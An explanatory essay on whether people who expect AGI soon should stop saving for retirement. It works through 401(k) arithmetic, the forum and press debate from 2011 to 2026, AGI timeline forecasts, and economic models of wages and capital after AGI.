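# Whether people who expect AGI soon should stop saving for retirement

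## What retirement saving does, and why expecting AGI puts it in question

Retirement saving means setting aside part of one's earnings to live on after work stops. In the United States, much of it goes into the 401(k), the usual workplace retirement account. Standard advice about how much to contribute assumes that the saver will grow old in an economy more or less like the present one. People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can, often doubt this. Some of them have stopped contributing, while others save as much as before or more. In November, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years. The first two people to reply argued against cutting back.

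### How retirement saving works

Suppose a single 35-year-old American earns $130,000 a year, plans to retire at 65, and puts 10% of that salary, $13,000 a year, into a 401(k). Why save that money instead of spending it now?

Economists explain retirement saving as consumption smoothing, which means moving money from times when a person is rich to times when they are poor, so that their living standards vary less. This makes sense because an extra dollar is worth less to a person the more they already spend. How fast that value falls depends on temperament, and economists measure it with a number called risk aversion (γ). In the usual formula, the value of an extra dollar to someone who spends c a year is proportional to c<sup>−γ</sup>. A retiree who spends half of what they spent while working therefore gets twice as much value from an extra dollar if γ is 1, and four times as much if γ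 is 2.

The state also encourages saving through tax-advantaged accounts such as the 401(k), which it taxes lightly on condition that the money mostly stays there until a set age. In an ordinary, pre-tax 401(k), workers' contributions are "untaxed until the workers withdraw money" (Dworak-Fisher 2007, *Employer generosity in employer-matched 401(k) plans, 2002–03*). In a Roth account, the worker instead pays income tax on the contributions now and normally none on withdrawals after age 59½. The 35-year-old has a marginal income tax rate (the rate on the last dollars earned) of 24%, so a pre-tax contribution of $13,000 cuts this year's tax by $3,120 and take-home pay by only $9,880. The 35-year-old also avoids the 15% capital gains tax they would owe on selling at a profit in an ordinary investment account.

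Using a flat 24% rate slightly overstates the tax relief. For 2026, the IRS (2025) set the standard deduction for a single person at $16,100 and the start of the 24% band at $105,700 of taxable income. On those figures, $8,200 of the contribution avoids tax at 24% and the other $4,800 at 22%, for total relief of $3,024. With the 2027 thresholds in Kiplinger's *New IRS 2027 Tax Brackets Are Set*, the relief is about $2,946. The difference is under $200 a year in both cases and doesn't affect the rest of the analysis.

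Many employers also offer a match, money that they add to a worker's account only if the worker contributes. In this example, the employer adds 50 cents for each dollar the worker contributes, up to 6% of salary, which comes to $3,900 a year. ICI, the trade association of American investment funds, uses the same formula to explain how a match works. This match is worth 3% of pay, below the 2025 median of 4% that PLANADVISER, a trade publication, reports from the fund manager Vanguard. The 35-year-old contributes more than the average employee, who put in 7.6% of pay. The employer matches only the first $7,800 of the yearly contribution, so the worker could drop the remaining $5,200 without losing any of the match.

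The savings also compound. Suppose the investments earn a real return (a return after inflation) of 5% a year. Each year's return stays in the account and earns returns of its own, so a dollar left alone for thirty years becomes $4.32. Early contributions therefore count for much more than late ones. The $16,900 that worker and employer pay in during the first year is worth about $69,600 at retirement, while the $16,900 from the final year has had no time to grow.

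Savers get tax relief in exchange for lock-in, a restriction or penalty on taking money out early. In the United States, this is usually a 10% penalty on top of income tax for withdrawals before age 59½, though there are several ways to avoid it. Most savers can accept lock-in, and some welcome it because it keeps them from spending the money. But a 35-year-old won't reach that age for more than 24 years, so lock-in is a bigger concern for one who expects the world to change beyond recognition in ten.

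If salary and contributions keep pace with inflation and the money goes in at the end of each year, the balance at 65 is

$16,900 × (1.05³⁰ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ $16,900 × 66.44 ≈ $1.12 million

in today's money, before income tax on the withdrawals. Worker and employer will have paid in $507,000 of it between them, and growth supplies the other $616,000 or so. The match, with its own growth, accounts for about $259,000. The result is sensitive to the assumed return: at 4% the balance is about $0.95 million and at 6% about $1.34 million. To get a feel for what $1.12 million buys, spread it evenly over thirty years of retirement. If the money goes on earning 5%, it pays about $73,000 a year before tax. Retirees tend to hold safer investments, and at 3% it would pay about $57,000.

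All of this assumes that AGI does not disrupt the future. If the 35-year-old stops saving and the forecast turns out wrong, this is what they stand to lose.

### The argument for stopping

People with short timelines expect AGI to arrive within roughly ten years. Some writers instead discuss transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This term is defined by AI's economic effects, whereas AGI is defined by what the machines can do. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models transformative AI as faster productivity growth combined with AI labour replacing human labour, at a date unknown in advance.

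In its simplest form the argument for stopping runs:

1. AGI will arrive before the saver retires.
2. Once it has arrived, either everyone dies or everyone becomes rich.
3. The dead have no use for a pension, and the rich do not need one.

So the $13,000 a year is wasted, and the saver would do better to use it now.

The two halves of the second step usually come from different people. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that Soares puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. Elon Musk expects abundance. In *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him telling people not to worry about "squirreling money away"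 for 10 or 20 years from now, because everyone will be able to have whatever they want. The two men expect opposite outcomes, but neither sees a point in saving for retirement. A good part of the argument's appeal is that people don't seem to need to decide which of them is right.

The argument is also closer to ordinary economics than it looks. Consumption smoothing means moving money towards the years in which people will be poorer. If they will have no later years, they have no reason to save for them. If they will be very rich later, saving moves money from a poorer self to a richer one. Suppose the 35-year-old will spend ten times as much at 65 as now. A dollar saved today still grows to $4.32, but with γ at 1 each of those dollars is worth a tenth as much to the saver as a dollar now, so the total is equivalent to 43 cents today. With γ at 2 it is equivalent to 4 cents. If the saver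 will instead spend half as much in retirement as now, the same dollar is equivalent to $8.64 with γ at 1 or $17.28 with γ at 2. Returns in a booming AI economy might be far above 5%, which would raise the 43-cent and 4-cent figures. Given its premises, the case for saving little is sound.

### Where the premises can fail

Young savers who expect AGI before they retire could be wrong about the date by many years and still see it arrive before retirement. Someone who is 35 in 2026 and retires at 65 will do so in 2056. If they expect AGI in 2034, it could come twenty years late and still arrive before they retire. A 60-year-old with the same forecast has no such margin, because they would turn 65 in 2031.

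But a forecast is a spread of probabilities, and people tend to talk about the middle of it. Soares's "more than 50%" is compatible with a large chance that the decade passes and most people are still alive. Ustice, replying to Annapurna, took a much more extreme case, arguing that a person who gives themselves an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which their whole life lies ahead of them. This seems right, though it shows only that the unlikely outcome deserves some money, not how much. Pensions also become pointless only when the economy changes, which could happen some years after AGI arrives.

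The claim that there are only two outcomes looks weaker. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) traces what would happen to incomes if governments did nothing. As long as AI remains a tool that needs human thinking alongside it, inequality rises at first and then falls back towards its earlier level. Once human thinking is no longer essential, labour's share of national income tends to zero and capital owners' share tends to one. In that economy everybody is alive and output is enormous, but a person with no assets has almost nothing to live on except what others choose to give. Musk imagines the same technology but draws the opposite lesson for savers, because he assumes everyone will receive a generous income whether or not they own anything.

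The model does not settle which of them is closer to the truth. Its result is a limit that the economy approaches under a stated assumption of no policy, and governments may well act. Output could also grow so large that even a small share of it would keep everyone in comfort. Still, the model describes a third outcome, besides death and universal wealth, in which savings could matter more than they do today. StanislavKrym, the other person who replied on LessWrong, made a similar point that if the world is heading for a permanent underclass, people who see it coming have a reason to stay out of it and no reason to run down their savings. The 35-year-old might also lose their job to AI at 45 and need savings to live on for the ten years before the abundance reaches them.

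People who stop saving also tend to assume they can start again if they turn out to be wrong, a premise the simple argument leaves out. This is partly right. Forecasts of imminent AGI will soon be tested, and someone who stops at 35 and changes their mind at 40 has 25 working years left. But part of the loss is permanent, because employers don't retroactively match contributions that a worker never made, and a dollar contributed at 45 instead of 35 misses ten years of growth. The law also limits how fast anyone can catch up inside the account. The ceiling on employee contributions is $24,500 in 2026 and $25,500 in 2027, or $34,000 for most people aged 50 and over (Percival, 2026, *401(k) contribution limit rises for 2027*). At the 2027 limits, the saver in the example could contribute $12,500 a year more than the usual $13,000, or $21,000 more from age 50. They would need a salary to do this,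 and may not earn enough if AI progress falls short of what optimists expect but still pushes down pay for office work.

### Decisions that stopping runs together

Someone who stops contributing has made several choices at once, and the reasons for one may not support the others. The first is how much to save, which depends above all on the chance that savings matter (q). This is the probability that the saver is alive at retirement in a world where their own savings noticeably change how well they live. In the simple argument, q is about zero. Almost any doubt about the argument's premises raises q, and the best amount to save may then be less than $13,000 but more than zero.

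Which account to use is a separate question from how much to save. Someone who thinks q is quite high might still dislike lock-in because they expect to want the money at 45. They could keep saving the same amount in an account that is easier to withdraw from. Someone else might cut their saving sharply but keep contributing to a 401(k) to get the employer match.

People who save less for retirement must also decide what to do with the money. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post written for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), treats this as a separate question from how much to save. The separation is right because spending the money on travel, giving it away and keeping it at hand for a bad year make sense under different beliefs about what AGI will bring.

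Someone who stops saving at 35 because they expect AGI by 2031 would also do well to decide now what they will do if they are still working in 2031.

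## How the advice has changed since 2011

People have been deciding whether to save for retirement if AGI is coming soon, and arguing about it, for at least fifteen years. In 2011 the question interested a small circle of transhumanists, who hope technology will carry humans far beyond their present limits. By 2026 a US Treasury Secretary was discussing it on Fox News. The date when people expect AGI has moved much closer, but the arguments have changed rather little.

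### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong, 2011–2015

In *Planning for the End of the Era*, Joshua Fox (2011) asked how people should save if they expect the Singularity, his term for the upheaval that decades of accelerating technology would lead to. Fox managed software development at IBM and was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that wanted the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to be benevolent. He reported that the institute's employees had "no retirement savings plan" and put their time into improving humanity's odds instead, which he took as a sign that they meant what they said. It isn't clear whether each of them had decided not to save or the small nonprofit just didn't offer a plan. The institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares now works.

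Fox was bothered that people who shared this expectation drew opposite conclusions from it. Followers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks technological progress will keep accelerating, had a reason to invest as much as they could, because labour loses value and the owners of capital gain as computers replace workers. But Kurzweil also expected the new wealth to reach everyone fairly soon, and a person who believed that could just as well save nothing. Others expected AI to improve itself until it far surpassed humans, and then either look after people or do them severe harm. In neither case would they care much about a pension. But anyone who expected to live for centuries needed more savings, and Fox suggested buying an annuity (a contract that pays an income for life) before insurers realised how long people would live.

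Fox also retold a suggestion the investor Peter Thiel made at a 2007 conference. Thiel thought that civilisation might collapse, in which case no investment would matter, or that growth might take off, in which case investments could pay enormously. He recommended holding whatever would do well at the extremes, such as insurance companies, which profit in good times and which governments rescue in bad ones. Fox himself advised savers to hedge by holding ordinary investments in case "all this transhumanism stuff is poppycock", adding some riskier technology investments, and giving money to research that might make the outcome better.

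Adam Zerner raised the subject on LessWrong on 24 February 2015 in *Saving for the long term*, a thread that drew 38 comments. He doubted that he should put money into a 401(k) that he couldn't touch until he was 59. It seemed to him that the money would be useful only in a narrow set of futures, and that saving it would leave him less time to work on startups and to learn.

One commenter put perhaps 7% of their income into retirement savings, mostly to collect the subsidies on offer, and a good deal more into ordinary investments. They reasoned that savings will matter a lot if only some people share in the wealth from a singularity, and won't matter if everybody does. So they thought a saver should plan for the unequal future, and also for problems such as burning out early or falling ill. When Zerner asked how likely each future was, the commenter declined to give numbers, saying they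 were not very relevant because a saver should consider only the futures in which saving makes a difference.

This is right about what to invest in, because an investment that pays off only in futures where the saver doesn't need money is worth very little. But it seems wrong about how much to save. A dollar spent today gives some enjoyment whatever happens later, while a dollar saved is useful only in some futures, so the saver needs to know how likely those futures are.

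### Pensions in AI safety circles, 2022–2024

In a memoir posted online in February 2024, a Londoner describes how he came to fear AI. At a party in London in summer 2022, he writes, an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI pursue the goals people intend) told him that nobody at the researcher's workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it.

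The memoirist is recalling what another man said about his colleagues, and he admits that his own memory is only so-so. Still, his account is more specific than Fox's, since these employees did have a pension to pay into. He spent the next few weeks wondering whether to put less into his own. In March 2023 he guessed that the chance of doom was about 20%. That June he hosted an event on AI policy and asked the 70 or so guests to mark their views on a graph. The largest cluster was at a 25% chance of catastrophe in around 20 years, and the next largest was at about 75% in around seven. He wondered again whether his pension was a waste of money, but he doesn't say that he stopped paying into it.

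Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) advised readers to save for retirement "to most (but not all)" of the usual extent. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought it very likely that an AGI built reasonably soon would destroy everything of value. But he also thought that AGI might not come for a long time, and that people who hadn't saved would then be unprepared for an ordinary future. He argued that people who aren't ready for a normal future will worry about it now, and that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a month at most. He preferred to speak of building up assets, because money might also be useful in a very strange future without retirement.

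A person can think doom is likely and still save most of the usual amount if they are unsure when it will come. Mowshowitz made the same point about debt. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 and plans to repay it if the world is still there has to prepare for repayment now, so they gain much less from the loan than they might think.

A LessWrong user gave the opposite advice later that year, telling people in their 20s to 40s to plan no more than 20 years ahead. The user argued that superintelligence would probably arrive within that time, and that even if it turned out well, savings would be pointless because a dollar would buy so much that anyone could live like the wealthy. The user added that happiness stops rising with income at about $200,000 a year, and that everyone would be able to afford that standard of living.

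Most of the replies were critical. One commenter pointed out how much depended on the word "likely", and thought short timelines justified saving less, but probably not nothing. Another said that happiness keeps rising with income, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Several objected to treating savings as money only for old age. A person who loses a job to automation may want a year to think, and if the first cures for ageing go to the highest bidders, money might keep someone alive until the price falls. One reader felt unsure about all the scenarios and kept saving mainly because it felt normal. The commenters didn't agree on a forecast, but most could think of some use for the money well before 65.

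When the memoir appeared in February 2024, readers compared their own approaches to retirement saving. One said they put money in their pension. Another regretted every dollar in their "super", as Australians call a workplace pension. Google had just announced Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI's video generator Sora had come earlier than this reader expected. They said the middle of their forecast had hardly moved, but they now thought AGI was less likely to arrive very late. That matters more for retirement saving than a change in the middle would, because much of a pension's value comes from futures where AGI arrives late.

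Jeff Kaufman was one of the commenters, and within days he turned his comment into a post, *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (Kaufman 2024). He thought that people in the United States who avoid retirement accounts because they expect either doom or plenty are often making a mistake, since the money is easier to reach than it looks. The people he described were still saving, but had moved their savings into accounts without restrictions. An AI researcher who "doesn't have a 401(k)" may be doing the same.

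### From the forums to the newspapers, 2025

In March 2025, David Denkenberger noted in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* that many people with short timelines advised saving nothing and that some advised saving more than usual. As a middle position, he proposed cutting saving in proportion to the chance that transformative AI arrives before retirement. A computer science student who replied planned to buy shares in AI companies as soon as he had money to save, to protect himself against losing work to AI.

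General readers heard about the non-savers that summer. Matteo Wong reported in The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) that some leading figures in AI risk, including Soares, were not saving for retirement. Rob Price interviewed a wider range of technology workers for Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*. His report later reached Chinese readers through Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), whose title means "They've stopped paying social insurance and plan to spend all their savings". A blogger reposted it there because Chinese readers were arguing about social insurance contributions. He thought people should be free to choose whether to pay.

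The clearest case in Price's report is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI runs out of control within a few years. Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28, two years before he joined OpenAI and five years before the press took an interest. He told Price that he had a lot of money, much of it from company shares, that he planned to have less of it each year, and that he knew many other AI researchers doing the same. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had also stopped saving for retirement. He said on a podcast that he found it hard to imagine his money sitting in an account until he was 60, when the world would be so different.

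Bricken's reason is not quite the argument from doom or plenty. It is closer to unease about lock-in, which changing accounts would relieve.

Price also met people who had drawn the opposite lesson. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI startup, saw the next few years as his last chance to build wealth for his children, because he expected people to stay in whatever economic position they held when AI took over the work. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubted all the grand forecasts but had increased his savings because AI made the future harder to predict. He warned that clever people who live and work together and read the same forums can find it hard to abandon an extreme view, a warning that applies to both the spending and the rush to build wealth.

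### Musk and his critics, 2026

Elon Musk brought the question to a mass audience in January 2026. The previous summer's stories had mostly been about what people did with their own money, whereas Musk was advising everyone else. On a podcast, he predicted that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he also expected AI to give people better medical care within five years than anyone can get now. He called himself more optimistic than most people but warned of social unrest along the way. He said that retirement saving would be irrelevant if any of the things he had described were true, but much of the coverage left out that condition.

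Financial advisers objected at once to Musk's advice. In RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026), Dean Anderson, founder of the New Zealand investment firm Kernel Wealth, called it poor advice and a major risk for most people. Business Insider consulted seven experts on retirement and AI, who thought that Americans should be saving more, citing household debt, weak wage growth and the shortfall in Social Security, the US state pension. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), the economist Allison Schrager shares Musk's hopes for AI and has bet on it through an index fund, but she doubts that it can suspend "the basic laws of economics".

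The best of these replies concern who would pay the income that Musk promises. John Nosta, who writes about innovation, called it a "coordination problem at the scale of civilization" that technology alone wouldn't solve. Emma Caplan-Fisher, in Moneywise's *Musk says saving for retirement ‘won’t matter’ in 10 or 20 years*, noted that no current policy would guarantee anyone such an income. This is a serious objection to Musk's reason for not saving, but it doesn't apply to Soares's, which is that he expects people to die before they would need the income.

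The advisers were also speaking to a different audience. Caplan-Fisher worried that people who already save too little would take Musk's advice as permission to save even less, and almost half of US households had no retirement savings in 2022. That is a good reason not to broadcast his advice, but it applies less to someone who has $200,000 in a 401(k), has thought about AI for years and is deciding whether to add to the account.

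In the same month, Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reported a poll of its newsletter readers. Of the roughly 200 who replied, about 94% said they would stick to their savings plans, and 6%, or about a dozen people, said they weren't worried about retirement and would let AI take care of it. The respondents chose to answer, so they aren't a representative sample, and the poll doesn't show when they expect AGI. Most of them may not believe the forecast. The poll does suggest that Musk's remark hadn't persuaded many people who read about money.

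Musk found a more prominent supporter in July. According to Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026), the Fox News host Sean Hannity asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether he believed Musk. "I do, but I think I would change the timeline," Bessent answered, adding that Musk is normally early. The timeline matters a lot to savers, because if plenty arrives ten years later than Musk thinks, a 55-year-old who stops contributing now could spend the first decade or more of retirement waiting for it. A month earlier, the Social Security trustees had reported that the programme's main retirement fund would run out in 2032, after which benefits would fall automatically by 22% unless Congress acted. If the plenty Musk predicts doesn't arrive, Americans may therefore need their own savings more than they do now.

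In October, Soares explained on a podcast why he isn't saving for retirement. He still has the 401(k) he opened while working at Google, which he left in 2014, but Gioino reports that he hasn't contributed to it for about ten years. If so, he stopped around 2016, long before ChatGPT and before most of the arguments on LessWrong. He told the host that he isn't "an AI job apocalypse guy", and his only reason for not saving is the risk of extinction. He doesn't think extinction is inevitable, and he works to prevent it. His position is close to the one Fox described at the same institute fifteen years earlier, but his forecast is shorter.

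Two days after Gioino's report, Musk repeated that saving for the distant future is pointless. Gerelyn Terzo (2026), in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion*, contrasted his fortune with a monthly Social Security cheque of $2,095. In International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026), seven experts again told workers to keep planning for retirement.

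On 18 November Annapurna put the question to LessWrong, mentioning a recent shift to shorter timelines, and also asked whether people were working less or getting through their bucket lists before superintelligence arrives. Ustice argued against cutting back and was trying to be more careful with money to get through whatever strange times are coming. StanislavKrym saw no point in hurrying through a bucket list unless superintelligence would take away one of the opportunities. Two quick replies can't show what LessWrong users as a whole do, but they resemble the replies of 2023, although people now expect AGI sooner.

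### What people do and what they advise

Almost no one who has stopped saving for retirement tells others to do the same. Kokotajlo, Bricken and Soares described their own choices, and the reader who regretted paying into a pension asked people not to treat the comment as financial advice. Most people who set out to advise others, including pessimists such as Mowshowitz, have recommended saving something. The main exceptions are the LessWrong user of 2023 and Musk, who is too rich to need a pension whatever happens with AI.

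This gap needn't be hypocrisy. People who stop saving know their own circumstances and bear the risk themselves. Kokotajlo has his shares to fall back on, and a well-paid AI researcher who turns out to be wrong at 40 can rebuild savings faster than most people. Someone who gives public advice has to consider readers without these advantages. The 35-year-old with a $130,000 salary and no stake in an AI company should therefore be careful about copying Kokotajlo, even if they share his forecast.

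It is also hard to tell what share of people with short timelines have stopped saving for retirement. The evidence consists of a few interviews, Fox's remark about his colleagues, a conversation at a party and Kokotajlo's impression of other researchers. These show that some well-informed people have stopped, and that several did so years before anyone reported it.

Shorter timelines have, however, made the question relevant to more people. When AGI was expected in thirty years, only people under about 30 would see it arrive before they could withdraw freely from a 401(k). With a ten-year forecast, nearly everyone under 50 would. People who stopped saving in 2011 haven't been proven wrong, because Fox wrote that year of changes over the coming decades and promised nothing by 2026. But someone who stopped then at 35 is now 50, has missed half of a thirty-year saving career, and still doesn't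 know whether they were right.

The old disagreement about what AGI would do to the value of savings is no closer to being settled, and the participants have put few numbers on it. The 2015 commenter preferred not to write any down, and Denkenberger left readers to supply their own. Soares gave a figure for how long humanity has left, but the chance that savings will matter depends only partly on that.

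## From an AGI forecast to the chance that savings will matter

To work out q, the chance that savings matter, a saver needs to estimate the chance that AGI arrives before they retire and the chance that savings still matter if it does. Forecasters have written a great deal about the first and much less about the second.

### When forecasters expect AGI

Most forecasts made in 2026 put the median date for AGI between 2030 and 2050. Metaculus, which combines predictions from the public, is near the early end. In mid-2026, its forecast drew on about 1,900 people and had a median of November 2030. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the February median as 2033.

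The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts similar dates. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians as of January: December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for his colleague Eli Lifland. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an earlier milestone, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

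In a February survey of 59 prominent people working on existential risk, the median date for AGI was 2033 and the latest was 2045. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years. People who work on AI risk may have chosen that work because they expect AGI soon, so they probably expect it earlier than AI experts in general do.

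A broader group of experts expects a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May by a panel of AI scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also said 80%, with a median of 2047. Part of the gap with the other forecasts may be due to the panel's demanding definition, which requires the AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

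For a saver, the chance that AGI arrives late matters more than the median forecast. Suppose two 35-year-olds both see a 50% chance of AGI by 2031. One sees a 5% chance that it won't have arrived by 2056, when they turn 65, and the other sees a 30% chance. They would probably agree about careers and AI policy, but the second is six times as likely to need an ordinary pension. Forecasts of the next few years don't show this difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* almost doubles its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to a bit below 30%, but doesn't estimate how much of the remaining probability falls after 2056.

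Forecasters disagree widely about these late dates. Metaculus shows a range of March 2028 to October 2036 beside its median. If the range covers the middle half of the forecast, as it seems to, the chance of AGI after 2056 is below 25%. In January, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving after 2195, although his median for AGI was less than five years away. For the expert panel, a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives 60% by 2056, and multiplying by 80% gives 48%. This rough estimate suggests that the median expert sees about an even chance that the 35-year-old will retire before AGI.

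These forecasts may need adjusting in both directions. In its August forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it, but a saver has to allow for government intervention. Even on that assumption, one of the forecasters gave a 20% chance that AI won't fully automate coding until after January 2035. The expert panel's forecasts may be a little slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The worked example uses a 70% chance of AGI before 2056, which falls between the panel's 48% and the 75% or more implied by Metaculus.

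Forecasts also change, sometimes by decades within a year. Kokotajlo's median forecast was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 by November 2020. He stopped saving for retirement that year, and his median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since.

### What a saved dollar buys in five outcomes

If AGI doesn't arrive before the 35-year-old retires, the $1.12 million in their 401(k) will buy what it would in an ordinary retirement. It might be worth more to them if weaker forms of AI have held down their pay. Even if AGI arrives when they are 75, they will already have lived on the money for ten years.

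Savings will be worthless if AI kills everyone, but a saver's own chance of dying matters more to them and can be higher than the chance of extinction. One safety researcher put the chance of AI taking over within ten years at 35%. The researcher mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive and would have a 25% chance of eventually killing everyone. Together, these estimates imply about an 18% chance that a given person is killed and about a 9% chance that humanity goes extinct.

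Estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, although they couldn't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. The 59 people in the February survey gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but people could still be alive and need money after disempowerment. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%. The 30% in the worked example is therefore pessimistic, though many people who have stopped saving would give a higher figure.

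If AGI creates abundance that everyone shares, savings will make little difference to how well the saver lives. Suppose public payments let everybody spend the equivalent of $1 million a year. The $73,000 a year that the 401(k) could provide would then raise the 35-year-old's spending by about 7%. But abundance on this scale could take a while to arrive. Metaculus forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. At that rate, which is extremely fast by historical standards, output would still take almost ten years to double. Only 35 people contributed to that forecast, so it deserves limited weight.

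Many people could also lose their jobs long before any general gain reaches them. On Metaculus, 28 forecasters expect just under 40% of Americans of working age and older to have a job five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% now. If the 35-year-old lost their job at 45, the 401(k) would hold about $213,000. At $60,000 a year, that would last around three and a half years before tax, much longer than the usual six-month emergency fund. Such a disruption raises q only if it lasts until the saver is 65 or has left them poor by then. Savings that support someone from 45 to 55 are also valuable, but as an emergency fund.

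In the remaining outcome, AI makes the owners of capital very rich while wages fall and governments do little about it. Savings could then matter more than ever. People who agree about everything else still disagree about how likely this outcome is.

### Whether capital will matter more after AGI

Wages could fall after AGI for the same reason that the price of anything falls when supply grows. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for what an economy produces:

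Y = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup>

Here L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × L<sup>a−1</sup> × K<sup>b</sup>. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows. An AGI that can do every human job has the same effect on L as a huge number of new workers.

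Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AI multiplied the supply of labour by ten while capital and technology stayed the same, wages would fall to 10<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 40%, of their old level. Under the same formula, each unit of capital would earn 10<sup>0.6</sup>, or about four, times as much as before. A person's investments would therefore become much more valuable even as their wages fell sharply.

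Capital and technology wouldn't stay the same, because AGI could build factories and do research. If capital also grows tenfold, wages return to where they started, and better technology could push them higher. Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years after AGI. He expects them to fall eventually, because innovation has to reach physical limits at some point, while land and energy remain scarce. In January 2025 he guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He also rejects the common reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something (work for which they give up less other work than an AI would), because even if they do, that work could pay too little to buy food.

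Retirees don't live on wages, so falling wages would hurt them indirectly. They would lose the option of going back to work, and Social Security would lose much of the payroll tax that funds it. Barnett does not predict that people will starve, since dividends, welfare or charity could support them.

Owning ordinary shares may not fully solve the problem. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that fear a sudden leap in AI productivity will reduce their income. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, outlined the paper and had AI agents write almost all of it. In the main version of the model, the leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves the households' share, so they consume 25% less than before. Dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, and those from other companies to 1.2 times. AI shares therefore pay out most when households need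 the money most. But much of the gain goes to founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet, and ordinary households can't buy a claim on that part.

This protection is also expensive. In the model, if the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If one leap in five kills everyone, the figure for AI shares drops to 20.5, because people pay less for insurance they might not live to use. Chen chose these inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't evidence that the leap is likely. A broad share fund would give the 35-year-old some protection against this outcome, but much less than a founder's stake would.

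The same model gives a reason to think that governments could prevent this outcome. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times as large and cuts households' share to a twentieth of what it was. Without help, households consume half as much as before. If the government takes 30% of what AI owners consume, wastes 27% of the proceeds and gives households the rest, they consume 3.5 times as much as before. The bigger the boom, the easier it is to make everyone comfortable. The model doesn't predict whether governments would impose the tax. Savers also can't count on the companies to share voluntarily. Metaculus forecasters see a 1% chance that, by five years after AGI, any AI company will have had to honour a promise to give away part of an enormous profit. Countries without large AI companies have less to tax, so people outside the United States have a stronger reason to own shares than Americans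 do.

Other objections came up in a LessWrong exchange in 2026. An AI researcher had advised people who expect AGI within a decade to take their trip to Italy now, because anyone in their thirties or younger would usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050. A commenter replied that if some of today's large companies survive the singularity, how much a person has invested when growth takes off might determine what fraction of cosmic resources they control for millions of years. It would then be foolish to spend $1,000 that could turn into $1 trillion by 2050 and buy parts of galaxies. The investment would have to grow by about 137% a year to reach that amount. The commenter thought this outcome was possible but far from certain, and that money might equally turn out to be worthless.

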